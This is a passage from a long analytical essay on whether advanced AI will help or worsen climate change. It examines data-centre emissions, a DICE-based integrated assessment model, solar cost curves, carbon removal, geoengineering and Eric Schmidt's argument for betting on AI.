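Friedman also overstates the physics. He compares the climate past its tipping points to a runaway train that even fusion could not stop. The melting of ice sheets and the death of forests can become irreversible, but warming from CO2 roughly stops when net emissions reach zero, so a technology that ended emissions in 2050 would still prevent a great deal of harm.

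He also writes the machine's lines himself. A real superintelligence might do more than repeat a plan, such as design a carbon tax that voters accept or find a bargain between countries that no diplomat has thought of. I doubt clever design is enough, because people have tried it. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 that would have returned the money through other tax cuts, and another in 2018 that would have spent it on clean energy. Canada paid most of the money from its fuel charge back to households, and the government still scrapped the charge for consumers in 2025. Some opponents misunderstood these policies, but others knew they stood to lose from them.

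### Who would own the answer

In Jacobin, Noah Gordon accepts that AI may produce astonishing inventions well before 2050, but he questions who would control them. He argues that technology may not change political relations quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe, and that even a well-meaning AI company may not dare to slow down while its rivals carry on. He thinks AI could fix the climate only under public control.

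Private ownership is a problem for inventions that help everyone but earn nothing. A company with a superintelligence would make more money from medicines or financial trading than from removing CO2, unless somebody paid for the removal. But public control doesn't guarantee lower emissions. State-owned companies produce around half of the world's oil and gas, and their governments rely on the income. State-owned companies also built the Chinese power lines that Friedman admires. The result in both cases depends on what the government wants, so the political problem Gordon hoped to solve remains. A government could also pay private companies for each tonne of CO2 removed, without owning any AI.

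### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei, an optimist, has considered such obstacles and lists five limits on intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. Slow experiments and public opposition are examples of two of these, but the other three also affect climate technology. Nobody has measured how most porous materials behave in damp air. Weather is chaotic, so forecasts get worse within days however good the model is. Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of energy for pulling CO2 out of the air.

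Amodei thinks these limits will constrain AI heavily at first, but that it will then get around all of them except physical law. Battery testing offers some support for this view. In 2019, researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Toyota Research Institute used machine learning on data from a battery's first 100 cycles to predict how many cycles it would last, with an error of about 9 percent. At four hours a cycle, that cuts a 1,000-cycle test from 167 days to 17. The method worked on one type of commercial battery and might fail on a new material that wears out differently.

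MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are bolder in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimating that a thousandfold increase in research effort would bring a century of technological progress in ten years. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but expect AI to increase research effort by far more than that within a decade of matching human researchers.

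Their first reason for not worrying more about experiments is that mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century of progress overall even if medicine supplied none. This may be true, but it is little help to the climate, which needs progress in particular fields that rely on experiments. Their other reasons are better. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments, and in materials science simulations can often replace experiments. Simulations are still imperfect, though. Three of the A-Lab's targets failed, probably because the calculated energies were wrong.

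### Factories that build factories

If robots could do nearly all physical work, industry would no longer need more people in order to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example. Suppose automated factories can build as many factories again in two years, and three quarters of them work on this while the rest make other goods. Their number then grows 1.75-fold every two years:

2 years × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.75 ≈ 2.5 years per doubling.

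After ten years there would be about 16 times as many. The two-year figure is a guess based on how long people take to build things now. New power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years, not counting permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how quickly robots would pay for themselves. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. Working around the clock, it might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year, for $25,000 a year in electricity, computing and repairs. It would then pay for itself in less than six months. Today's robots are far less capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expect rapid improvement.

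Even without such robots, the world's solar capacity has doubled about every three years over the past decade, which is close to a doubling every two and a half years. Automated factories could spread that pace to steelworks, heat pumps and power lines, which would be a large gain, but they would start small. If they made 1 percent of the world's industrial goods in 2035 and doubled their output every two and a half years, they would make roughly 16 percent as much as today's whole industry by 2045.

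Permits may be the harder obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that delay would become very expensive, and that any country that waived its rules would soon have most of the world's industry. Even if so, that industry would not necessarily be clean. They note that authoritarian countries might grow faster because their governments are more willing to ignore environmental rules. Moving industry to another country also would not connect wind farms elsewhere to the grid.

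### Is cheap technology a substitute for political will?

The best reply to Friedman is that people do not need willpower to buy something cheaper and better. Solar power is the natural test of this reply. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, by about 20 percent each time total installed capacity doubled.

A cheap technology can spread with little policy support, as solar panels have in Pakistan. The country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of its grid's capacity. Households, farms and factories bought them without any government plan directing them to, because grid power was expensive and unreliable.

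Government support had brought the price down, though. From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity. Other countries copied the policy, and Chinese manufacturers, with help from their own government, built huge factories to meet the demand. This early political support made solar panels cheap enough to spread later with little of it.

AI might replace part of this expensive early phase. With a 20 percent fall per doubling, the price after n doublings is

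starting price × 0.8^n.

Halving the price takes 3.1 doublings, or roughly nine years at solar's recent pace. An AI-designed product that started at half the price would therefore be about nine years ahead, and one that started at a tenth of the price would be about 31 years ahead. This is the strongest argument I know for expecting a superintelligence to help the climate, and it applies best to products that are still expensive, such as clean steel or jet fuel.

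Solar power also shows that a low price does not remove every obstacle to cutting emissions. A new solar farm has to cost less than other new power plants to get built, but to close an old coal plant it has to cost less than the coal alone, since the plant's owners have already paid to build it. New solar farms also need a grid connection. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, solar farms, wind farms and other power projects finished in the United States in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to opening, compared with less than two in 2008. Panels became much cheaper over the same period. Electricity also makes up only about a fifth of the energy that the world's consumers use, so even free panels would leave much of the work of cutting emissions undone.

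Low prices can do more to cut emissions than Friedman thinks, though the optimists underestimate how much of the job doesn't depend on price. France, Norway and Pakistan all changed quickly, but each had either a determined government or customers with their own strong reasons to buy.

### Removing carbon

Carbon removal could in principle make up for lost time. The laws of physics leave plenty of room for improvement. The least energy needed to separate one mole of CO2 from air is

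R × T × ln(1/x),

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature and x the share of CO2 in the air. At 25°C and 427.7 parts per million this comes to 19.2 kilojoules, or about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Present machines use roughly 2,000, mostly as heat. At a removal rate of 5 Gt a year, the minimum is about 600 terawatt-hours, or 2 percent of the world's electricity. At today's efficiency it is 10,000 terawatt-hours, about a third as much energy as all the world's electricity. A much better filter material would make an enormous difference, and an AI system might well find one.

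The machines would still have to be huge, because every tonne of CO2 is spread through at least 1.3 million cubic metres of air, and fans or wind have to move all that air past the filter. Removal by the newer methods would also have to double 11.3 times to get from today's 2 million tonnes a year to 5 billion. If it grew as fast as solar capacity has, this would take about 34 years. Gordon mentions climate scenarios in which carbon removal grows a thousandfold in two or three decades, which is about the same pace.

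Solar power kept up that pace because people want electricity. Buried CO2 is of no use to a buyer, so governments would have to pay for removing it or force polluters to pay. Even at $100 a tonne, far below today's prices for air capture, removing 5 Gt a year would cost $500 billion a year. A further tenfold fall in price would make this much easier to accept, but spending $50 billion a year would still need political approval. A low price therefore does less to reduce the need for political will for carbon removal than it does for solar panels.

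### Reflecting sunlight

Spreading particles in the upper atmosphere may have the opposite problem of being too cheap. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme which started small and grew for 15 years would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year. It would need specially designed aircraft and, by the end, more than a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, compared with the roughly 43 billion tonnes of CO2 that people emit annually. Dozens of countries could afford this. One of them could change the weather for everybody else, and a neighbour whose rains failed might blame the programme whether or not it was the cause.

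No treaty establishes who may decide whether to use solar geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, governments could not even agree to set up an expert group on it. In 2023, Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments after an American start-up released sulphur dioxide from balloons there without seeking permission.

Andrew Ng hopes for better climate models, but these would need measurements, which politics also limits. A Harvard team planned to release at most about two kilograms of particles from a balloon to see how they behaved. Indigenous Saami leaders and environmental groups objected to a test flight in Sweden that would have released no particles, and the team called it off in 2021. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

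Reflecting sunlight would also have to continue for much longer than the wait it made possible. If particles hid the 0.2°C of warming from ten years of waiting, aircraft would have to keep releasing them for most of the 87 years it would take to remove, at 5 Gt a year, the CO2 emitted during the wait.

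## A model in which AI makes warming worse

People who call AI bad for the climate usually mean that it runs on electricity, much of which comes from coal and gas. Economic growth from AI is a less familiar effect, but it could be far larger. If AI makes the world richer, people will build, buy and travel more, and emissions will rise unless the economy becomes cleaner at least as fast. In August 2026, three economists put both effects into one model, along with the ways AI could help, and found that AI adds to warming.

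### What AI data centres emit

Most earlier estimates of AI's own emissions relied on proxies such as chip shipments, which don't show where the chips run. Location matters because a kilowatt-hour of electricity causes about 7 grams of greenhouse gas emissions in Sweden and 554 in Poland.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from public records. They found direct evidence of AI hardware or AI-specific construction at 181 sites, and used features such as liquid cooling and high power density to identify others. They then multiplied each site's electricity use by the emissions rate of its local grid or its own generators.

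| | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (MtCO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57.2 | 20.4 |
| 2030, current policies | about 250 | 68.7 |
| 2030, grids follow national pledges | about 250 | 53.6 |
| 2030, grids on a path to net zero by 2050 | about 250 | 48.3 |

Under current policies, AI's electricity use grows 4.4-fold and its emissions 3.4-fold. Grids are getting cleaner, but not fast enough to stop emissions from rising. In Oregon, where the grid gets cleaner quickly, AI's electricity use nearly doubles by 2030 while its emissions roughly halve. AI's emissions fall in only 6 of the 80 countries and American states in the inventory.

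The uncertainty range for 2030 under current policies, 60.8 to 73.9 Mt, is too narrow. It reflects uncertainty about how much power each site will draw, but not about which sites count as AI sites or how clean the grids will be.

### Gas turbines on site

Many developers in the United States don't want to wait years for a grid connection, so they plan to install gas turbines next to their data centres. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply 20 percent of the electricity for American AI data centres in 2030. Most of it will come from simple turbines that waste their exhaust heat, and a cleaner grid won't reduce their emissions.

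In Texas, AI data centres would emit about 17 Mt in 2030 if the grid stayed as it is. The grid's expected improvement would lower that to 10 Mt, but on-site gas would raise it again to 16 Mt. On the net-zero path, on-site generation in the United States adds about 17 Mt, which is 35 percent of the world total for AI data centres. This addition is more than the emissions of AI data centres in all other countries combined.

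The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a range of 15 to 27 gigawatts for on-site gas capacity at data centres by 2030. Developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than they need, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. With 50 percent extra capacity and near-constant use, those plants would produce roughly 90 to 160 TWh a year. Xie and colleagues' figure for the United States works out at only 35 TWh, because they count documented projects at AI sites. Their emissions estimate could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high, since only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building, and turbines are scarce.

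### Small for the climate, large for the grid

The IEA's figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store email. These centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and the agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. It expects their emissions to reach about 350 Mt in 2035, slightly below the lowest emissions figure that Stern and colleagues compare with AI's savings.

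These amounts are small on a world scale. The 68.7 Mt from AI sites in 2030 equals 0.18 percent of present fossil emissions. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2, ten years of emissions at the IEA's figure of 350 Mt a year would warm the world by less than 0.002°C.

The demand affects local grids much more. The IEA warned in its November outlook that data centres are pushing some grids towards their limits, and 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026) reports that fewer than 100 projects together can match Britain's peak demand. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that American electricity use will grow by close to 2 percent this year, mainly because of data centres, air conditioning and industry.

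Companies can make their emissions look smaller by buying renewable energy certificates and subtracting the matching emissions, even if their servers run on gas power at night. Google's reported emissions still rose 54 percent between 2019 and 2024, and Microsoft's rose 23 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*.

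### Why efficiency has not lowered AI's electricity use

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to the IEA. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres still grew by 50 percent in 2025. The amount of AI work, measured in tasks of the same kind, must therefore have grown at least

10 × 1.5 = 15-fold.

The growth comes partly from more users and partly from more energy-intensive uses. Making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

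In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) see this as a rebound effect. When computing gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on more of it by adding AI to search engines, office software and phones. The paper objects to companies that cite lower energy per query as proof of sustainability while their total energy use rises. Its authors think anyone who wants to build more data centres should have to show that total energy use, water use and pollution will fall.

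The argument has merit, but its proposed burden of proof could be too strict, depending on where one draws the boundary of the analysis. A growing heat pump factory uses more electricity every year and still lowers emissions, because its products replace gas boilers. To find out whether AI does the same, one has to compare its own emissions with its effect on emissions elsewhere in the economy.

### AI inside a climate-economy model

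Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) made that comparison in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* by adding AI to DICE, William Nordhaus's integrated assessment model. Richard Tol is unlikely to be alarmist about climate change. In 2014 he took his name off the summary of an IPCC report because he thought it exaggerated the risks.

DICE treats the world as one economy with an imaginary planner. Labour and capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) produce output, production causes emissions, and emissions cause warming. Warming destroys part of output, about 3.1 percent at 3°C. In each five-year period, the planner divides what is left among consumption, investment and emissions cuts to make people as well off as possible over the long run.

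In the model by Ye and colleagues, AI has its own capital and workers. AI equipment causes emissions because it uses a lot of energy and because manufacturing it emits too. AI also speeds up economic growth, partly by helping people invent things and partly by letting machines do work that people do now. A larger economy has more capital, which emits more.

AI also has two helpful effects. It cuts emissions directly at no extra cost, for example by tuning factories and power grids. It also reduces the damage from warming by helping people adapt, for instance through better flood warnings.

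In words, emissions before any climate policy are

the share left after AI's direct savings × (emissions from ordinary capital + emissions from AI capital).

In symbols,

E = (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI).

K is the value of ordinary capital, and K_AI is the value of AI capital. The two σ terms are carbon intensities, measured here as annual emissions per dollar of capital, and Ω is the share of emissions that AI saves. Economic growth has no separate term because it acts by increasing K. Climate policy then removes a share μ of the emissions, so (1 − μ) × E reaches the atmosphere.

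In 2020, the model's starting year, AI capital was worth $0.95 trillion and emitted 0.2316 kg of CO2 per dollar, or 220 Mt in total. Ordinary capital was worth $294 trillion. If it emitted about 40 Gt, that is roughly 0.14 kg per dollar, so AI capital starts out emitting about 1.7 times as much CO2 per dollar.

Nobody knows how much AI will add to growth, so Ye and colleagues model two futures. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology such as computers and the internet. It raises productivity by a total of about a quarter of a percent over the first decade, and income per person is 14 percent higher by 2100 than without AI. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and income per person grows by 4.1 percent a year in 2100, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. This increase is similar to those of the three earlier industrial revolutions, which raised growth 2.1- to 2.5-fold.

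### Results with weak and strong climate policy

Under weak policy, which the paper calls business as usual, the average carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 percent a year, reaching about $43 in 2100. Under this policy, the world warms 3.4°C by 2100 without AI, 3.5°C if AI resembles past information technology, and 4.2°C if it resembles an industrial revolution. The table breaks down CO2 emissions in 2100. The direct savings are the difference between the other published figures.

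| GtCO2 in 2100, weak policy | AI like past information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| World without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by economic growth | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved directly by AI | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| World with AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |

People in the model are still better off with AI. In the milder future, AI raises their welfare as much as a permanent 7.6 percent rise in consumption would, and in the other future, as much as an 87 percent rise. The extra warming cancels part of this gain, and how much depends mainly on climate policy.

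| Climate policy | Warming in 2100 (milder future / industrial revolution) | Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5°C / 4.2°C | 21% / 27% |
| Carbon tax that maximises welfare | 2.8°C / 3.3°C | 4% / 1% |
| Limit of 2°C | 2.0°C / 2.0°C | 11% / 3% |

The tax that maximises welfare in the model would let warming far exceed the Paris Agreement's limits, because DICE puts a fairly low price on warming. The 2°C limit costs more but still preserves 89 to 97 percent of AI's gains. It also makes AI a better investment, since less warming means a larger economy in which to use AI. In the industrial-revolution scenario, the planner's best AI investment in 2100 rises from 5.1 percent of output under weak policy to 12.7 percent under the 2°C limit. The results support a carbon tax, although the paper's title sounds like a case against AI.

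The results also depend on how much harm warming does. Ye and colleagues tested a harsher assumption, that 3°C of warming lowers economic growth by about 0.6 percentage points every year. Under weak policy, climate costs then equal 106 percent of the gains from AI that resembles past information technology, so the world would be better off without it. With the welfare-maximising tax, they equal only 8 percent of the gains. Strong policy therefore protects AI's benefits under either assumption about warming's harm.

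### The break-even test

Ye and colleagues also asked how large AI's direct savings would have to be to cancel its other effects under weak policy. They found that AI would have to lower the whole economy's carbon intensity (emissions per dollar of output) by about 28 percent in the milder future and 90 percent in the industrial-revolution future. For 2050, they compare the smaller cut to moving the world from Cambodia's present carbon intensity to Greece's, and the larger one to moving from Pakistan's to Sweden's.

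The emissions table gives a rough check. In the milder future, the world would emit 61.8 + 12.8 + 9.9 = 84.5 Gt in 2100 before any direct savings. Getting back to 61.8 Gt requires a cut of

1 − 61.8 ÷ 84.5 = 27 percent,

which is close to the published 28. For the industrial-revolution future, the same calculation gives

1 − 61.8 ÷ 123.4 = 50 percent,

far below the published 90. Feedback may explain some of the gap. If AI's savings limited warming, the planner would invest more in AI, which would add emissions and require still larger savings. But the difference is too large to take the 90 percent at face value, and a range of 50 to 90 percent is safer.

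Even 27 percent is well above the limit in Ye and colleagues' model, which caps AI's direct savings at 10 percent of emissions. The emissions table shows that AI reaches this cap by 2100 in both futures (8.3 is 10 percent of 84.5, and 12.3 is 10 percent of 123.4). Ye and colleagues chose the other numbers so that AI saves 3 Gt in 2035, which is about 7 percent of today's emissions and roughly midway between Stern and colleagues' estimate and the IEA's. AI therefore reaches more than two thirds of the cap by 2035 and adds very little over the next 65 years, while the emissions from growth and computing keep rising.

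The finding that AI raises emissions on balance follows almost directly from that cap. Ye and colleagues varied the cap in 2,000 random runs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A cap of 28 percent is 3.6 standard deviations above the average, so only about one run in 6,000 would draw a cap that high. The runs also varied AI's carbon intensity, which changes the break-even point, but they could hardly have shown AI lowering emissions in 2100.

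The cap has some justification, since it is higher than the IEA's estimate and the savings Stern and colleagues estimate also come to less than 10 percent of total emissions. But both estimates describe existing kinds of AI in 2035. Extending them to 2100 assumes that AI could transform the economy as much as steam power did without getting much better at saving energy.

### Where 220 million tonnes comes from

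The model's starting figure for AI emissions is almost eleven times the figure in Xie and colleagues' inventory, even though the inventory is for four years later, but the two figures measure different things.

| Estimate | Year | Data centres | What it counts | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 2024 | AI sites | Electricity | 20.4 Mt |
| IEA electricity use, converted by Ye and colleagues | 2020 | All | Electricity | 123 Mt |
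| Ye and colleagues' starting point | 2020 | All | Electricity, construction and equipment | 220 Mt |

It is reasonable to count the energy used to make chips and construct buildings, which Ye and colleagues estimate is about two thirds of the energy that data centres use. Including it triples the inventory's figure to about 60 Mt, still much less than 220 Mt. Most of the remaining difference comes from counting every data centre as AI, including those that hosted websites and online shops in 2020.

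Ye and colleagues then divide these emissions by AI capital alone, which they estimate from investment in AI companies. That investment includes money spent on salaries and on buying other companies, not just on equipment. The carbon intensity of 0.2316 kg per dollar is therefore the emissions from one group of assets divided by the value of another, and this mismatch affects every later year in the model.

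If the correct starting figure were a tenth as large and nothing else changed, computing would add 1 Gt in 2100 in the milder future and 4 Gt in the industrial-revolution future, bringing total emissions to 68 and 78 Gt. AI would still raise emissions above 61.8 Gt, but the increase would shrink by more than half in the milder future and by two thirds in the other. By the simple calculation above, the cuts needed to break even would fall to 18 and 29 percent. The 18 percent cut is within the range of savings that Ye and colleagues consider possible.

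### Computing and growth in 2100

The computing forecast also requires a carbon intensity for AI equipment in 2100. Ye and colleagues assume that in 2020 this intensity falls 3.4 times as fast as that of the rest of the economy, and that the difference in rates shrinks to zero by 2050. The faster early fall makes sense because power grids are getting cleaner faster than cement works or aircraft. It is less clear why the difference disappears by 2050, when many data centres could be running on almost entirely clean power.

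The amount of AI capital grows enormously in the meantime, from $0.95 trillion in 2020 to $51.5 trillion in 2050. Even if emissions per dollar fell by 5 percent every year, AI equipment would emit

$51.5 trillion × 0.2316 kg × 0.95^30 ≈ 2.6 Gt

in 2050, more than seven times the IEA's figure for all data centres in 2035. An increase on that scale is possible if AI spreads through the whole economy. But the 40.4 Gt from computing in 2100, almost as much as all the CO2 that people emit today, comes from multiplying one uncertain long-term assumption by another. It says very little about real data centres.

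The estimate for economic growth has a similar weakness. In the model's milder scenario, output per person is about 14 percent higher by 2100, but growth alone raises emissions by 21 percent, because automation replaces workers with machines and the model assumes that every dollar of ordinary capital emits the same amount. The IEA expects AI to help mostly office work and services in rich countries, where extra growth takes relatively little energy. It estimates that faster growth would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, while AI could save about 3 percent. Growth could therefore cancel anywhere from a third of the savings to more than all of them.

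The model may also overestimate emissions in a world without AI. In that scenario, CO2 emissions rise from about 43 Gt today to 61.8 Gt in 2100, and the world warms by 3.4°C, while the IEA expects almost 3°C under current policies. The same AI-driven growth would add fewer emissions in a cleaner economy.

All of these criticisms suggest that the extra warming is lower than 0.1 or 0.8°C, but faster growth still requires carbon intensity to fall faster. If AI raises growth from 1.8 to 4.1 percent a year, the carbon intensity of output has to fall about 2.3 percentage points a year faster just to cancel the extra growth. It fell by about 1.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, so the pace would have to more than double.

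### A superintelligence that makes clean energy cheap

The model leaves out the inventions that optimists hope AI will deliver, such as fusion power and better batteries. Ye and colleagues fix the future carbon intensity of ordinary capital in advance, and AI can lower it only through the capped savings. They also keep DICE's assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, which AI does not change.

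DICE makes it fairly easy to see what would happen if AI did lower that cost. Companies in the model cut emissions until the next tonne costs as much to cut as the carbon price. The share they cut is

μ = (p ÷ b)^(1/1.6),

where p is the carbon price and b the cost of cutting the last and most difficult tonne, roughly $500 in 2100. With the weak-policy price of $43, companies cut about 22 percent. If AI made clean technology ten times cheaper, b would be $50, and the same weak price would lead them to cut 91 percent. Emissions in the industrial-revolution future would fall from 111 Gt to about 12 Gt, far below the level without AI.

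Breaking even in 2100 would take a much smaller improvement. By the same formula, the cost of the last tonne would have to fall by 57 percent in the milder future and 78 percent in the industrial-revolution future. The price of solar panels has fallen by far more than that since the 1970s. The model's main result could therefore reverse if AI lowered the cost of clean technology, although these figures leave out any extra growth that cheap energy would cause.

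This version would be too optimistic in a different way. In DICE, companies adopt a cheaper technology as soon as it is profitable, without delays from permits, grid queues or old power plants. A breakthrough in 2080 would also come after most of the damage. A superintelligence that helped engineers build better fusion reactors could also help them find cheaper gas.

The industrial-revolution future is also mild by the standards of people who expect superintelligence soon. Their economy would grow much faster than 4.1 percent a year. The median answers of Anthropic's staff, for example, implied growth of 17.1 percent in 2030. If growth stayed at that rate for ten years while carbon intensity kept falling by 1.8 percent a year, emissions would rise

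1.171^10 × 0.982^10 ≈ 4-fold.

Shortages of fuel, factories and power lines would probably prevent an increase that large. But the calculation shows that the faster AI makes the economy grow, the less time there is to replace fossil fuels before emissions rise sharply.

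## Eric Schmidt's case for betting on AI instead of restraining it

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, opposes limiting AI's electricity use, even if building AI raises emissions. He thinks AI is more likely than restraint to solve the climate problem.

### What Schmidt said

Schmidt chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological competition. He spoke at its summit on AI and energy, held on 26 September 2024 according to SCSP's *Memo to the President on AI & Energy* (2024), and the press reported his remarks in October. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, he listed some ways to save energy, such as better battery materials and lower losses in power lines, then said that AI's "enormous needs" would exceed all these savings. "We're not going to get there through conservation," he said.

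The interviewer then asked whether the world could supply the energy AI needs and still meet its climate goals. Schmidt replied that the world would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He admitted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it."

Schmidt was arguing against limits on AI's energy use, not against safety rules. In his testimony to Congress seven months later, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he warned of unpredictable behaviour in AGI and of AI that helps people make biological weapons, and accepted that AGI might need regulation.

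At the hearing, the committee's chairman asked Schmidt how AI would help the climate. Schmidt said that climate change was real but that the industry needed too much energy to give up any source of it. In return, he said, AI would discover new materials and energy sources, and "the future will be so much cleaner and so much more efficient" (Iyer, 2025, *Transcript*). He also said that superintelligence could arrive within a decade and that America had to reach it first.

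Schmidt has since talked more about power supply than about climate. In a March 2026 interview published by The Singju Post (2026), he discussed a 92-gigawatt power crisis at American data centres. *Eric Schmidt* (2026), a commentary he wrote for Fortune that month, urged technology companies to build data centres next to their own power plants. His reasons were household electricity bills and the AI race, and he did not mention the climate.

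Schmidt has a stake in that advice. *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* (Blum, 2026) reports that he co-founded and chairs Bolt Data & Energy, which plans data centres with their own power supply in West Texas. Bolt intends to start with natural gas and grow to 1 gigawatt, then add wind, solar, batteries and eventually nuclear power on the way to 10 gigawatts. Schmidt told Blum that the goal includes "minimizing climate impact". He also invests in fusion, so he could profit from a clean energy breakthrough. But Bolt would earn money from its data centres whether or not AI helped the climate.

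### Does restraint gain little?

Schmidt's bet makes sense only if restraining AI would achieve little, developing it faster makes a climate solution more likely, and the world has to choose between the two.

Schmidt was right that the world would miss its most ambitious climate goal, since the UN now calls a breach of 1.5°C unavoidable. But further emissions cuts still matter a great deal. The UN projects more than 1.5°C of warming either way, but 0.7°C less if countries fully keep their promises than under current policies.

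Schmidt's explanation for the failure also weakens his case for betting on AI. If countries are too disorganised to install the clean technology they already have, they may also fail to install what AI invents. Lower prices would get around this problem for solar panels, but less so for power lines or carbon removal.

Limiting AI's electricity use in particular would save little, though, and here Schmidt has a good point. Nelder (2026), in *Data Center Emissions*, cites an estimate that planned American data centres could add up to 662 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, equal to 45 percent of the emissions of the country's power industry. Developers will probably never build many of them. If they built them all and ran them for thirty years, the warming would be about

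0.662 Gt × 30 years × 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt = 0.009°C.

Hattiangadi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Schmidt, arguing that the race to build AGI could bring forward the tipping point for catastrophic and irreversible climate change. The direct effect is small. Ten years of emissions at 662 million tonnes a year comes to 6.6 billion tonnes, which the world now emits in about eight weeks, so the world would reach any given temperature about eight weeks sooner.

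Their warning is more convincing if it includes indirect effects. Economic growth from AI could add far more emissions than data centres do. Governments might also put off other climate policy because they expect AI to solve the problem. If that delayed the decline in emissions by a year, it would add 43 Gt, more than twice what those data centres would emit in thirty years.

### Does speed make a solution more likely?

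Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks, replied to Schmidt soon after the summit in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*. He argues that nearly all of AI's supposed benefits are still promises, while the evidence that it harms the environment is much stronger. He also accuses Schmidt of treating different kinds of AI as one. Large generative models use most of the power, but specialised systems are more likely to help the climate. Marcus quotes the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who wrote that "LLMs are not the AI we need to address climate change".

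Some of Marcus's objections now look weaker. He doubted that generative AI could do much for the climate when it could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles. Anthropic's Claude, a generative model, has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026, so a general model might contribute to climate research as well. Marcus also feared that further scaling could increase the environmental harm by "many orders of magnitude". AI data centres emitted about 20 million tonnes in 2024, and a thousand times that would be more than half of the world's fossil emissions, so an increase of many orders of magnitude is implausible.

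His distinction between kinds of AI has held up better. Most of the documented savings still come from specialised systems, and no material discovered by AI has yet become a product that cuts emissions. Building larger chatbots faster would improve wind forecasts only indirectly. Marcus suggests moving money from chatbots and video generators to AI designed for climate work, which would be a sensible hedge for anyone unsure when superintelligence will come.

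Speed could still be worthwhile if it leads to a superintelligence that does what specialised systems cannot. Writing for Project Syndicate, Elsayed-Ali (2025) calls predictions about AI and the climate by technologists including Schmidt and Sam Altman "wildly optimistic". Schmidt is less optimistic about fusion. He told Congress that, despite decades of research, it would not arrive soon enough to meet the data centres' needs.

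Marcus also objects to who is placing the bet. He wants independent scientists to estimate its costs and chance of success, and he wants the public to have a say. This is fair because Schmidt did not say how likely the bet was to succeed, and the result would affect everyone.

### Does the world have to choose?

Schmidt's remark presents two options, constraining AI or letting it solve the problem. A third is to build AI and require clean power for it. SCSP, his own think tank, described something close to this in its summary of the summit. It thought AI's huge demand for energy could accelerate the move to clean power if the country planned for it.

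At the 2025 hearing, David Turk, a former deputy secretary of energy, said that renewables and storage were the quickest and cheapest power to add. They would make up 93 percent of the capacity added to American grids that year. Schmidt agreed that it made no sense to shut down renewables, but he wanted more natural gas too.

The obstacle is often the grid connection. Haq (2026), in *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation*, reports that by October developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, to avoid waiting for a connection. More than 1,700 gigawatts of solar, wind and storage projects were in the same connection queues in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because solar farms produce much less per gigawatt than gas plants and many queued projects will fail. Still, there is clearly no shortage of clean projects.

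Haq, who runs an organisation that promotes clean energy, also warns that AI's growth will not automatically bring clean power, because data centres run equally well on gas. Some communities now fight solar farms and power lines because they suspect the electricity is for data centres, so careless expansion of AI could slow the clean projects that Schmidt also wants.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matters most. It compares building AI as fast as possible with a slower approach, in degrees of warming. The inputs are invented, although one of them, 20 Gt, is about what the planned American data centres would emit over thirty years.

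| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence by 2040 if companies hurry | 60% |
| Same chance with restraint | 40% |
| Chance that it delivers a climate solution in time, if it arrives by 2040 | 25% |
| Warming avoided if it does | 0.5°C |
| Extra emissions from building faster | 20 Gt |
| Extra chance of an AI catastrophe from building faster | 1 percentage point |
| How bad the catastrophe is | As bad as 10°C of warming |

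Speed raises the chance of superintelligence by 20 percentage points, so the expected climate benefit is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.5°C = 0.025°C.

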